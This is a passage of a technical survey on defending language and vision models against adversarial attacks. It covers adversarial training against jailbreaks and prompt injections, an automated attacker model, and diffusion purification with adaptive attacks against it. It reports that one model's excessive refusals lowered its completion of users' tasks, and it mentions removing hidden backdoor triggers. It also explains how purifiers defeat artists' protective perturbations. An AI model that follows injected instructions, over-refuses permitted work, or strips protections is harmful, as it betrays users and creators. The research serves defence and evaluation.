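| Gemma 2B | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% | 336 s / 457 s |

Training takes minutes and greatly reduces attack success, but it makes every model less useful and Mistral's answers much worse. The evidence for the new penalty is weaker, because ER-CAT also gives the safety part of the loss one fifth of the weight it has in CAT, which could explain why Vicuna and Mistral answer better than under CAT. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty fivefold, the results changed with no clear trend.

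### Mixtures with text and harder examples

MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) trains on reworded harmful requests as well as perturbed embeddings, so training also covers changes too large for the embedding budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO.

Zhang and colleagues leave the attack alone and change how training combines the losses. CAT averages the loss over a batch of examples, so a few requests that still defeat the model count for little. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the new weights stay within an information-theoretic distance r (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of equal weights. This reduces to minimising

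λr + (λ + κ) · log( mean_i exp( L_i / (λ + κ) ) )

over λ ≥ 0 as well as over the model's parameters, where L_i is the loss on example i and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A small λ concentrates training on the hard cases. Take four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5. If λ + κ is 10, the hard example gets 33% of the weight, and if λ + κ is 1, it gets 95%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on 40 harmful requests, using direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks, including GCG. The table shows the average attack success across all four, then the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. For CAT and CAPO, it shows the version of WARDEN that recalculates λ at every step, and for MixAT, the version that learns λ gradually.

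| Training | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% / 100% | 85.0% / 100% | 5.0% / 100% |
| CAT | 7.5% / 90% | 10.0% / 100% | 6.3% / 100% |
| CAT with WARDEN | 6.3% / 97.5% | 5.8% / 95% | 4.5% / 100% |
| CAPO | 22.6% / 97.5% | 44.1% / 97.5% | not tested |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% / 47.5% | 20.6% / 95% | not tested |
| MixAT | 1.3% / 97.5% | not tested | 3.1% / 90% |
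| MixAT with WARDEN | 0% / 100% | not tested | 1.3% / 100% |

MixAT gives the best protection on Zephyr, and the model still answers nearly all the harmless requests. On Mistral, attacks succeed half as often against WARDEN as against CAPO, but on Zephyr the WARDEN-trained model answers only 19 of the 40 harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues describe WARDEN as reducing usefulness about as much as the methods it builds on, which does not fit the Zephyr result.

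Small differences in the table mean little, because for most of the attacks one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. On Llama 3, the average attack success was 1.3% for the CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues released and 6.3% for the one that Zhang and colleagues retrained. That gap is wider than the one between CAT with and without WARDEN. The averages also understate the risk, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. GCG alone succeeded on 32.5% of requests against CAT on Mistral.

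The harmless requests are an equally coarse test. At 95% confidence, a model that answers all 40 could still refuse up to about 7% of such requests in use, far too many for a service that aims to answer 99.9%. They are also a poor measure of the quality of longer answers. Zhang and colleagues' CAT version of Mistral answered every harmless request and lost less than one point on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while Fu and Wang's lost most of its win rate. Part of the gap probably comes from the different tests, though the two groups also used different releases of Mistral and different settings.

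### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors that one of a model's inner layers produces and trains the model to give the right output anyway. Casper and colleagues proposed the approach in 2024, using attacks that did not target a particular harmful answer. They found that the training sometimes helped remove a model's response to hidden triggers planted in its training data.

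The inner search still takes most of the computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight rounds of PGD take about two thirds of it. They studied language models that classify text instead of writing it, and reduced the computation in two ways.

Their first way to reduce computation is to find the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model. To make the copy, they score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by how active it is and how strongly it affects the loss, then remove the lowest-scoring quarter. A perturbation found on the copy still works on the full model, and each training step needs about 20% less computation.

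The second saving is a low-rank update. He and colleagues freeze the model and train only a correction to its inner vectors,

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R picks out a few directions in the vector h, and W and b supply new values along those directions. This leaves 0.0118% of the parameters to train, or about 118,000 in a model with a billion. A correction at the last token alone failed, because the attention mechanism carries perturbations forward from earlier tokens. It had to cover a stretch of tokens at the end of the input and worked best in early or middle layers.

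Together, the two changes reduced the computation per step by 29.6% on average, with what He and colleagues call a moderate loss of robustness. That reduction is small compared with the 299-fold reduction from abandoning text search.

### Injected instructions

A model should refuse a jailbreak. If it encounters a prompt injection, it should instead ignore the injected instruction, which may look harmless, and finish what the user asked for.

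In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried continuous adversarial training for this purpose on Llama 3.1 8B and found no benefit over training on fixed text examples. They tested three placements of ten trainable vectors, in or after the injected text, and optimised the vectors for five or ten steps per example. In a test of fixed attacks, the six resulting models followed between 2.2% and 7.0% of the injected instructions, while the model trained on fixed text, without any search, followed 1.8%. Ten steps protected better than five but did more damage. One of the two models at 2.2% scored 25.9% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

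Chen and colleagues therefore went back to searching over text. For each training example, a second language model proposes eight wordings of the injection, the model in training responds to each, and a third model scores the responses. This repeats for 30 rounds, and training uses the most successful of the 240 attempts. With 19,157 examples, the model in training writes about 4.6 million responses. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours, not counting the calls to the two helper models.

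They also changed the loss. The usual choice, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains a model to prefer one answer to another while staying close to the original model. Here the original model is the wrong anchor, because it obeys injections. The SecPO loss is

−log σ( β · log [ p_θ(y_w | x_inj) / p_0(y_w | x_clean) ] − β · log [ p_θ(y_l | x_inj) / p_0(y_l | x_clean) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, β a constant, y_w the answer to the user's task, y_l the answer to the injected instruction and p_0 the original model. DPO would show p_0 the input with the injection, x_inj. SecPO shows it the same input without the injection, x_clean, so the comparison is with how the original model behaves when nobody is attacking. CAPO made a similar choice in 2024, when Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing the original model's input made training unstable.

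The table gives the share of injected instructions that Llama 3.1 8B followed. The first row uses fixed attacks. In the next three rows, an attacker searches for injections that defeat the model under test. The attacker gets up to 800 attempts per case in the first two searches and ten in the third. Usefulness is the average score on six ordinary benchmarks.

| Test | No defence | Fixed text, DPO | Searched text, DPO | Searched text, SecPO |
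|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Usefulness | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 47.5% |

Results on the fixed attacks don't reliably predict results on the others. Training on searched text with DPO scores slightly worse than training on fixed text in the first row but far better in the next three. Chen and colleagues compared the continuous variants with fixed text only on the fixed attacks, so their result doesn't show how those variants would perform against an attacker who adapts. They also trained the variants with DPO, not with the loss that worked best. These limitations less easily explain the damage to usefulness.

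Training on perturbed embeddings is a reasonable substitute for training on text attacks when the model has to learn to refuse recognisably harmful requests. Such a request stays recognisable under a small perturbation, and the trained models resist GCG, which searches for adversarial text against the defended model itself. Nobody has shown that the substitute works for prompt injections, where the model must tell whose instruction it is reading. A developer who uses it still needs to test the trained model with an attack that searches for adversarial text.

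Reusing stored text attacks may be the better way to save computation. Chen and colleagues used the injections found against Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, in 7 hours on 8 processors. Genetic search then succeeded in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text, and the model's usefulness did not fall noticeably. Speculative decoding, an existing method in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, made the trained model generate text about 2.6 times as fast without retraining the small model, and the fixed attacks still failed.

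### What the leading laboratories report

The largest laboratories train against injected instructions on a far greater scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent and patch them before outsiders exploit them.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, then described an attacker model trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. The attacker, GPT-Red, trained against a group of defender models. It earned a reward when an injection worked. A defender earned a reward for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task, so it could not succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest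 model in July 2026.

The reported failure rates for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections, which a user types into the conversation. This measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data. In a re-run of a public competition on injections hidden in outside content, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts, and none of the human-written attacks from the competition worked. On attacks and task types that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training, including the more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. They say robustness "remains far from solved".

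OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for excessive refusals, but the announcement gives no refusal rates.

Chen and colleagues independently tested the previous model, GPT-5.5, which was trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red. With up to 800 attempts per case, genetic search defeated it in 11.3% of 80 agent tasks. An earlier study reported 86% for GPT-5.2, though with its reasoning switched off. Other safeguards and general improvements may explain part of the difference.

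Anthropic also trains its models against attacks, according to Wallace and colleagues, who cite its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a benchmark of 1,838 agent tasks with injections, Chen and colleagues found that the later Claude Opus 5.0 followed 2.2% of the injections and GPT-5.5 followed 20.8%. But Opus completed only 58.2% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 60 tasks without attacks, Opus completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals. The gap without attacks is eight tasks, so its size is uncertain, but each excessive refusal counts against a reliability target.

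## Diffusion purification: the method and its use in front of generative models

Unlike adversarial training, purification requires neither access to a model's parameters nor a guess about the attack. A developer can therefore put one purifier in front of several models, or in front of another company's model.

### Earlier purifiers

Purification is older than diffusion models. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) traces it to a 2014 defence by Gu and Rigazio, who used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce clean images from corrupted ones. In 2018 Samangouei and colleagues used a GAN instead. Their method, Defense-GAN, searches the images the generator can produce for the one closest to the input, and passes that image to the classifier. A generator trained only on clean images should not be able to reproduce the perturbation. Later purifiers used energy-based models,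 which give every image a number, lower for more plausible images. The purifier repeatedly adjusts the input slightly to lower this number, while adding a little random noise.

A purifier can fail by preserving the perturbation, or by changing the picture so much that the classifier gets it wrong. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* compares purifiers in front of a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it, had 99.4% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, probably because it rebuilt the perturbation too. The best GAN purifier had 94.0% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy, and the diffusion purifier, DiffPure, had 93.8% and 90.6%. On CIFAR-10, an energy-based purifier reached 54.9% robust accuracy and DiffPure reached 81.4%.

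The attack in these tests only approximates the purifier's gradients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack and measured a robust accuracy of 48.0% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 (*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*).

### The DiffPure algorithm

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model without further training. It measures time on a scale from 0, the untouched image, to 1, pure noise. To purify an input x_a, which may or may not contain a perturbation, the program does the following:

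1. Take the purification depth t*, which the developer has fixed in advance.
2. Mix in random noise n by the usual formula, x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · n.
3. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001. Each step takes one network evaluation.
4. Give the result to the protected model.

Denoising takes 100 steps at a depth of 0.1. The depth was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 0.15 for ImageNet with 4/255, and 0.4 or 0.5 for the faces with 16/255.

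DiffPure's procedure does not depend on the type of perturbation. With a depth of 0.125, a single DiffPure purifier gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 70.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% under the ℓ2 attack and 55.0% under the spatial attack, which nearly always defeated the classifiers trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. The stronger attacks of later years would lower these figures, but protecting against several types of attack is an advantage over training against one. However, diffusion models are sensitive to colour, and DiffPure cannot remove corruptions that alter an image's colours.

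### Two theorems about depth

The case for adding noise rests on a theorem about two distributions. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) measures how easily an observer could tell samples of one from samples of the other. The first theorem states that

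∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only when the two distributions are already the same. As noise accumulates, clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart. This is a case of a general rule, since putting two distributions through the same random process can never increase the divergence between them. The theorem gives the direction of change but does not specify how much noise is enough.

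The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original x. In terms of α, and with δ for the perturbation, it states that with a chosen probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C · √(1/α(t*) − 1) + ½ C_s · ln(1/α(t*)).

C depends on the number of values in the image and on the chosen probability, and C_s bounds the size of the network's outputs. At depth zero, α is 1 and both later terms are zero, so only the perturbation remains. Both terms grow with depth.

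The bound is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.9 and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is about 27, whereas a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5. The bound also includes the full length of the perturbation at every depth, so the theorem cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original, only that the guarantee weakens as the depth increases.

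The experiments support the trade-off better than the bound does. On CIFAR-10, increasing the depth from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. Clean accuracy keeps falling as the depth increases further. Robust accuracy peaks and then falls too, because a classifier cannot recognise an object that the noise has wiped out. The best depth also varies with the attack, so it has to be tuned even though the purifier needs no retraining.

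### How much of the perturbation the noise hides

A small calculation shows how much work the noise leaves for the denoiser. Take α = 0.9, which is roughly DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, and put the colour values on a scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then allows a shift of 16/255, or about 0.063, in each value. After noising, a clean colour value follows a normal distribution with variance 1 − α = 0.1. The attacked value follows the same distribution with its centre moved by √0.9 × 0.063, or about 0.06. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

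α · 0.063² / [2(1 − α)] = 0.9 × 0.063² / 0.2 ≈ 0.018.

An observer who knew both possible values and saw one noisy sample would do barely better than tossing a coin.

But an image has 3,072 such values. The noise in each is independent, so the divergences add. The total is about 54 if the attacker shifts every value by the full amount. The noise brings the two versions of the image closer, but an observer who knew both and saw the whole noisy picture would still pick the wrong one only about once in ten million tries. To bring the total down to 1, α would have to fall to about 0.14, which takes roughly 440 of the 1,000 steps. By then the original image has a weight of only 0.38, against 0.93 for the noise, and much of its detail can't be recovered.

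The observer in this example has the original image for comparison, which a purifier does not. The theorem concerns whole distributions of images, and the divergence between those is at most 54 and may be far smaller. Noise may also disrupt a perturbation's effect on a classifier long before the perturbation becomes undetectable, because a classifier is not an ideal observer. Still, most of the perturbation survives the first half of the algorithm as a faint pattern under the noise, and the denoiser can remove it only to the extent that it treats the pattern as noise. A network trained on photographs will often do so, since the pattern resembles no feature of a photograph, but this is not guaranteed because ordinary training includes no attacked images.

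*ADBM* (2024) similarly criticizes DiffPure for using a model built to generate images rather than to remove perturbations. It proposes training the diffusion model on a path from attacked images to clean ones. Someone then has to choose the attacks for training, so purification loses some of the independence from the attack that made it attractive.

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) addresses the loss of image content during purification. Its method pulls the image back towards the input at each denoising step, and repeats the whole purification several times so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed. The pull preserves the content but seems to preserve the perturbation too. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the guided purifier had higher clean accuracy than DiffPure (74.2% against 68.2%) but much lower accuracy under an attack adapted to the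 defence (0.4% against 30.3%).

### Choosing the depth for each input

Using a fixed number of noise steps doesn't account for differences in how strongly inputs were attacked. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the classifier labels a photograph of a dog correctly after purification with 60 steps but labels it a frog after 100, although the two purified pictures look the same to a person. Another image in their paper still contains a harmful perturbation after 100 steps.

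Their method, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs. It uses the score, which is the direction in which a small change to an image would make it more probable under the distribution of clean images. The length of the score tends to be small for clean images and to grow with the size of a perturbation. Since the estimate depends on the noise level at which the program computes it, SSNI averages over several levels and calls the length of the average s(x). It then sets the depth to

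t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp[ −(s(x) − μ)/τ ]),

where μ is the average of s over 5,000 clean images, τ controls how sharply the depth responds, and b allows depths above t*. If t* is 100 steps and b is zero, an input with a typical clean score gets 50 steps of noise, and one with a very high score gets nearly 100.

Adding SSNI to DiffPure raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.7% to 93.3%, which removes about a third of the errors on clean images. Robust accuracy rose from 48.0% to 48.6%, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 3.3. SSNI needs additional network evaluations to estimate the score. It mostly benefits ordinary users, because the purifier damages their images less.

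### When the protected model generates

A purifier in front of a classifier may change the input in any way that leaves the label the same. When the model instead edits, describes or imitates a photograph, any detail the purifier removes may be missing from the output.

Autoencoders show the difference clearly, because their whole task is to reproduce the input. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, a 2024 conference paper, clean the input of a variational autoencoder with the autoencoder itself. An attacked image typically gets an abnormal code from the encoder, and the decoder then rebuilds it badly. The method looks for a small correction e to the input x that maximises

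E[ log p(x + e | z) ] − D_KL( q(z | x + e) ‖ p(z) ),

where z is the code, q the encoder's distribution over codes, p(x + e | z) the decoder's distribution over images and p(z) the distribution of ordinary codes. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards an ordinary code. The search works like projected gradient descent with a limit on the size of e, except that the defender runs it.

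Yang and colleagues developed the method mainly for classifiers that read the code, but report that it can also protect the autoencoder's own output. The limit on e is useful there because it restricts how far the purifier can change each colour value, and therefore how much it can damage a clean picture, whereas DiffPure may rewrite any part of an image. The limit also prevents the purifier from undoing a large perturbation.

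### Speech

AudioPure applied DiffPure to audio, and later purifiers adapted the approach to speaker verification, which checks whether a recording comes from a given person. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the denoising half of AudioPure and attacked the system again. The error rate was very close to the full purifier's at every depth they tried, which shows that the added noise alone provided most of the protection.

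They then replaced the random noise with noise that a network chooses for each recording. The purified recording is

x̂ = w_x · x + w_n · [ λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · n ],

where u(x) is a pattern of fixed length from the network, n is random noise, λ sets the mixture, and the weights w_x and w_n set how much of the recording and of the noise to keep. Training leaves the verification system frozen and adjusts the network so that clean and attacked recordings both score as similar to the original speaker. Without the step-by-step denoising, purification takes about 1.4% of the recording's duration.

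A verification system outputs a similarity score, so the cleaned recording need not be pleasant to hear. For recordings that people will listen to, Bai and colleagues add a diffusion denoiser after the learned noise. Attacked recordings then scored 3.59 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality on which undamaged speech scores about 4.6. The noise therefore seems to protect the model here, while the denoiser restores the signal. A speech translator or voice converter would need the denoiser, because errors in the sound would carry over into its output. The speech result does not show whether the same holds for images, where the perturbations and the protected models differ.

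### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question or instruction, and write text. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, built DiffCAP, a purifier for these models. Like SSNI, it chooses the depth for each image, but it uses a different signal. At each step, DiffCAP adds a little noise, runs an image encoder and compares the resulting vector with the previous one. While a perturbation still controls the encoder's output, adding noise changes the vector a lot. Once two successive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and starts denoising.

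Fu and colleagues also prove that an attacked image regains its correct label after enough noising, but the proof assumes that the classifier correctly labels the noised version of the clean image at every noise level up to the last, where the image's weight is below 1%. No classifier could meet that condition for most images, so the proof is better read as motivation for the stopping rule than as a guarantee.

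The table gives results for LLaVA 1.5 on 500 images per task. Each cell shows the score on unaltered images, then the score under an attack with a budget of 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs, and TextVQA consists of questions about text that appears in them.

| Defence | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
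|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% | 37.1% / 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained encoder | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% | 27.6% / 10.9% |
| Trainable JPEG compression | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8% / 45.8% | 34.6% / 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3% / 66.0% | 20.9% / 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3% / 68.5% | 28.3% / 28.9% |

Both diffusion purifiers make attacked images almost as useful as clean ones, but purification also lowers the model's performance by an amount that depends on the task. DiffPure lowers the captioning score by 9 points from 115.5, because a caption needs only the main content of a picture. Reading a sign requires fine strokes, and DiffPure destroys enough of them that the model loses more than two fifths of its correct answers. DiffCAP halves that loss by adding less noise. Its higher captioning score on clean images is probably due to chance,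 because on another sample it lowered the score from 125.9 to 122.2.

The comparison with the adversarially trained encoder probably overstates the purifiers' robustness, because the attacker in this table computes gradients through the protected model but does not know about the purifier in front of it.

Most diffusion purifiers also work at one fixed image size, and resizing images to fit does more damage than the noise the purifiers add. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of an agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent answered TextVQA questions and, in a simulated web shop, chose one of five products on a 960-by-540-pixel page. The paper's main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the region the model attends to and less elsewhere. When the researchers followed its official procedure and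 shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it, the agent lost 35.7 percentage points of accuracy on TextVQA photographs that had not been attacked. The loss fell to 4.0 points when they instead purified the photographs at full size in overlapping tiles.

Part of that improvement comes from purifying each photograph more times. The 4.0 figure comes from a vote over 20 purified copies of each photograph, and the 35.7 figure from a vote over eight. When the full-size version averaged the scores of only four copies, it lost 10.8 points. A random purifier produces a different picture each time, so small print may survive in one copy but not another. An evaluation therefore has to include the number of copies the service purifies and how it combines the answers. Each extra copy also requires more computing.

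In the web shop, the attacker was a seller who altered one product photograph so that the agent would choose it. The perturbation budget was 64/255, large enough for people to see, and the attacker optimised the perturbation to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply. The full-size purifier kept accuracy at 85.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. Simple operations such as JPEG compression or rounding the colours kept accuracy at 40.0% at most for the same loss on clean pages. Heavy JPEG compression kept it at 68.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. This attacker, too, was unaware of the defence.

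Lin and colleagues also found that estimating noise levels and masks from the input added no robustness over a fixed noise level with the same loss of performance on clean inputs. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where adjusting the depth improved clean accuracy but hardly changed robustness. The reason to choose the depth for each input is that it degrades clean images less, and there is little evidence that it stops more attacks.

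### Purifying text

*CoDefend* (2025) uses a diffusion purifier for the image and adds a defence for the text based on prompt optimisation. The text needs separate treatment because the noising formula has no direct equivalent for discrete tokens, and changing a few random characters or words can change a sentence's meaning.

Paraphrasing is the nearest counterpart to purification for language models. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the protected model receives only the rewritten version. This should work well against attacks such as GCG, which append a string of odd tokens to a harmful request. Because the string has no meaning, a paraphrase tends to drop it and leave the plain request, which the protected model can refuse. An image purifier similarly keeps what is plausible and removes the rest.

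The analogy between paraphrasing and diffusion purification fails when the attack is in the text's meaning. If a jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in a story, a faithful paraphrase keeps both the story and the request. Similarly, a paraphraser that preserves a document's content also preserves any injected instruction. Removing everything that looks like an instruction would damage recipes, manuals and emails that ask for something. The paraphraser is also a language model, so an injected instruction may take control of it. A diffusion purifier can fail to remove a perturbation, but it doesn't have this weakness because it cannot follow instructions contained in an image.

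Lost detail is also a more serious problem for text. Changing one character can break program code, and rewording a contract clause may change its legal effect. A user who asks for a translation or a correction needs the model to see the exact words. A service could exempt such requests from paraphrasing, but attackers could then phrase their requests to qualify. The developer can ask for a looser or closer paraphrase, but no formula like the one for α predicts what will survive.

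### Photographs for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

DreamBooth can fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of one person so that it can generate that person's face. Perturbations in the photographs can spoil the result. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents UDAP, a purifier for such perturbed photographs.

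UDAP relies on a deterministic sampler called DDIM, which the program can also run in reverse, turning a picture into noise and back again. For a clean photograph, the round trip returned nearly the same picture, with an average error of 0.004. For perturbed photographs, the error was between 0.034 and 0.669, depending on the perturbation. UDAP uses this error as a measure of contamination:

1. Encode the photograph x into Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, z.
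2. Run the sampler ten steps towards noise and ten steps back, then decode the result.
3. Compute the squared difference between the decoded picture and x. If it is at most 0.004, decode z and stop.
4. Otherwise, adjust z by a gradient step that reduces the difference, and return to the second step, for at most 100 rounds.

Step 3 compares against the perturbed photograph itself, so the method works only if the sampler reproduces the face better than it reproduces the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues argue theoretically that perturbed images must have large errors. Their argument assumes that the perturbation strongly changes the network's noise estimates, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

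Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on four CelebA-HQ photographs per person and then used to generate new pictures of each person. The table compares UDAP with DiffPure and with GridPure, another diffusion purifier. Each cell gives a score for how well the generated faces match the real person (higher is better), then the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face. Fine-tuning on unperturbed photographs gave 0.63 and 9%.

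| Perturbation | No purification | DiffPure | GridPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 / 87% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.48 / 21% | 0.57 / 14% |
| Mist | 0.51 / 12% | 0.56 / 10% | 0.58 / 11% | 0.61 / 11% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 / 55% | 0.58 / 14% | 0.58 / 11% | 0.62 / 9% |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 / 59% | 0.33 / 46% | 0.46 / 33% | 0.51 / 22% |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 / 73% | 0.31 / 54% | 0.35 / 48% | 0.53 / 24% |

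UDAP restored most of the likeness in every case. It lowered the match score for clean photographs only from 0.63 to 0.62, because most of them passed the test in step 3 early. It worked about as well when the perturbation came from a different version of Stable Diffusion.

The match score is sensitive to the stopping threshold. On a mixture of clean and perturbed photographs, raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 cut the score from 0.63 to 0.28. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so a user whose photographs are harder or easier to reconstruct might need a different value. Two of the five perturbations, Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak, are designed to survive purification in general, but none of the five was optimised against UDAP.

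### Removing protective perturbations

Zheng and colleagues call these perturbations attacks and the people who make them malicious users, but the papers that introduced the perturbations describe them as protection. Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop others from generating fake pictures of someone, MetaCloak to prevent unauthorised imitation of a person or subject, and Mist to keep diffusion models from copying a painter's work. An artist or a private person adds the perturbation to an image before publishing it, so that a model fine-tuned on the image produces badly degraded images.

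For these people, the table shows how well someone can defeat the protection. When MetaCloak protects a person's photographs, a stranger who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them gets faces that hardly resemble the person. If the stranger runs UDAP on the photographs first, they recover most of the likeness. DiffPure, a defense built for classifiers, recovers nearly half of the likeness without any adaptation to Stable Diffusion. The figures are for photographs of faces, so they do not directly show how much of a painter's style purification would recover. But nothing in the methods is specific to faces, so an artist who relies on Mist has little reason to expect better protection.

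A purifier cannot distinguish between the two uses. A photographer whose own training images have been sabotaged and a stranger who has copied someone else's portraits give it the same kind of input and want the same output. An adversarial perturbation is defined as one that makes a model's output wrong, but whether a failed imitation is wrong depends on whether the person in the pictures agreed to it, and the pixels do not contain that information. A company that purifies every uploaded image to keep its editing service dependable will therefore also strip the protection from images whose owners wanted it. To avoid this, the company would need to check separately who owns an image and what they permit, for example through a signed record attached to the file.

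An artist who perturbs an image to protect it is in a worse position than an ordinary attacker, because the artist has to choose the perturbation before publishing. An attacker can study a service's latest purifier and optimise a new perturbation against it. Copies of the artist's image stay in circulation for years, and anyone who has saved one can wait for a better purifier and apply it.

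## How robust purification is when the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker optimises a perturbation against the purifier and the protected model together. To compute the gradients for PGD, the attacker must backpropagate through the classifier and every denoising step. Evaluators long found the full calculation impractical, so they used approximations, which weakened their attacks and made purifiers look more robust than they were.

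### Gradients through a hundred random steps

Computing gradients normally requires storing the results of every layer until the program has worked backwards through them. DiffPure runs a deep network 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image, which amounts to thousands of layers, and memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) report in *DiffAttack* that an earlier attack, which stored every layer's results, could not handle 30 steps on a large graphics processor.

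Evaluators have tried several ways to compute or approximate gradients through a purifier. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forwards but, in its simplest form, computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. The adjoint method, used in DiffPure, solves a differential equation backwards instead of storing the intermediate results, so the numerical solver limits the accuracy of its gradients. A surrogate purifier removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which fit in memory. Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives exact gradients but takes about twice as long.

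Measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack approximates the gradients or computes them exactly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 80.4% with BPDA, which approximates the gradients, and 43.5% with exact gradients. For an energy-based purifier, which takes 1,500 small steps, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 44.1% to 8.4%.

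However, exact gradients do not always give the strongest attack. *Keep It Real* describes an image compressor, Hyperprior, that kept a classifier at 78.8% accuracy under an attack with exact gradients. Replacing those gradients with random numbers gave about the same accuracy, so the exact gradients had contained no useful information. Using gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor reduced accuracy to 1.0%. A careful evaluator therefore tries several kinds of gradient and reports the lowest accuracy.

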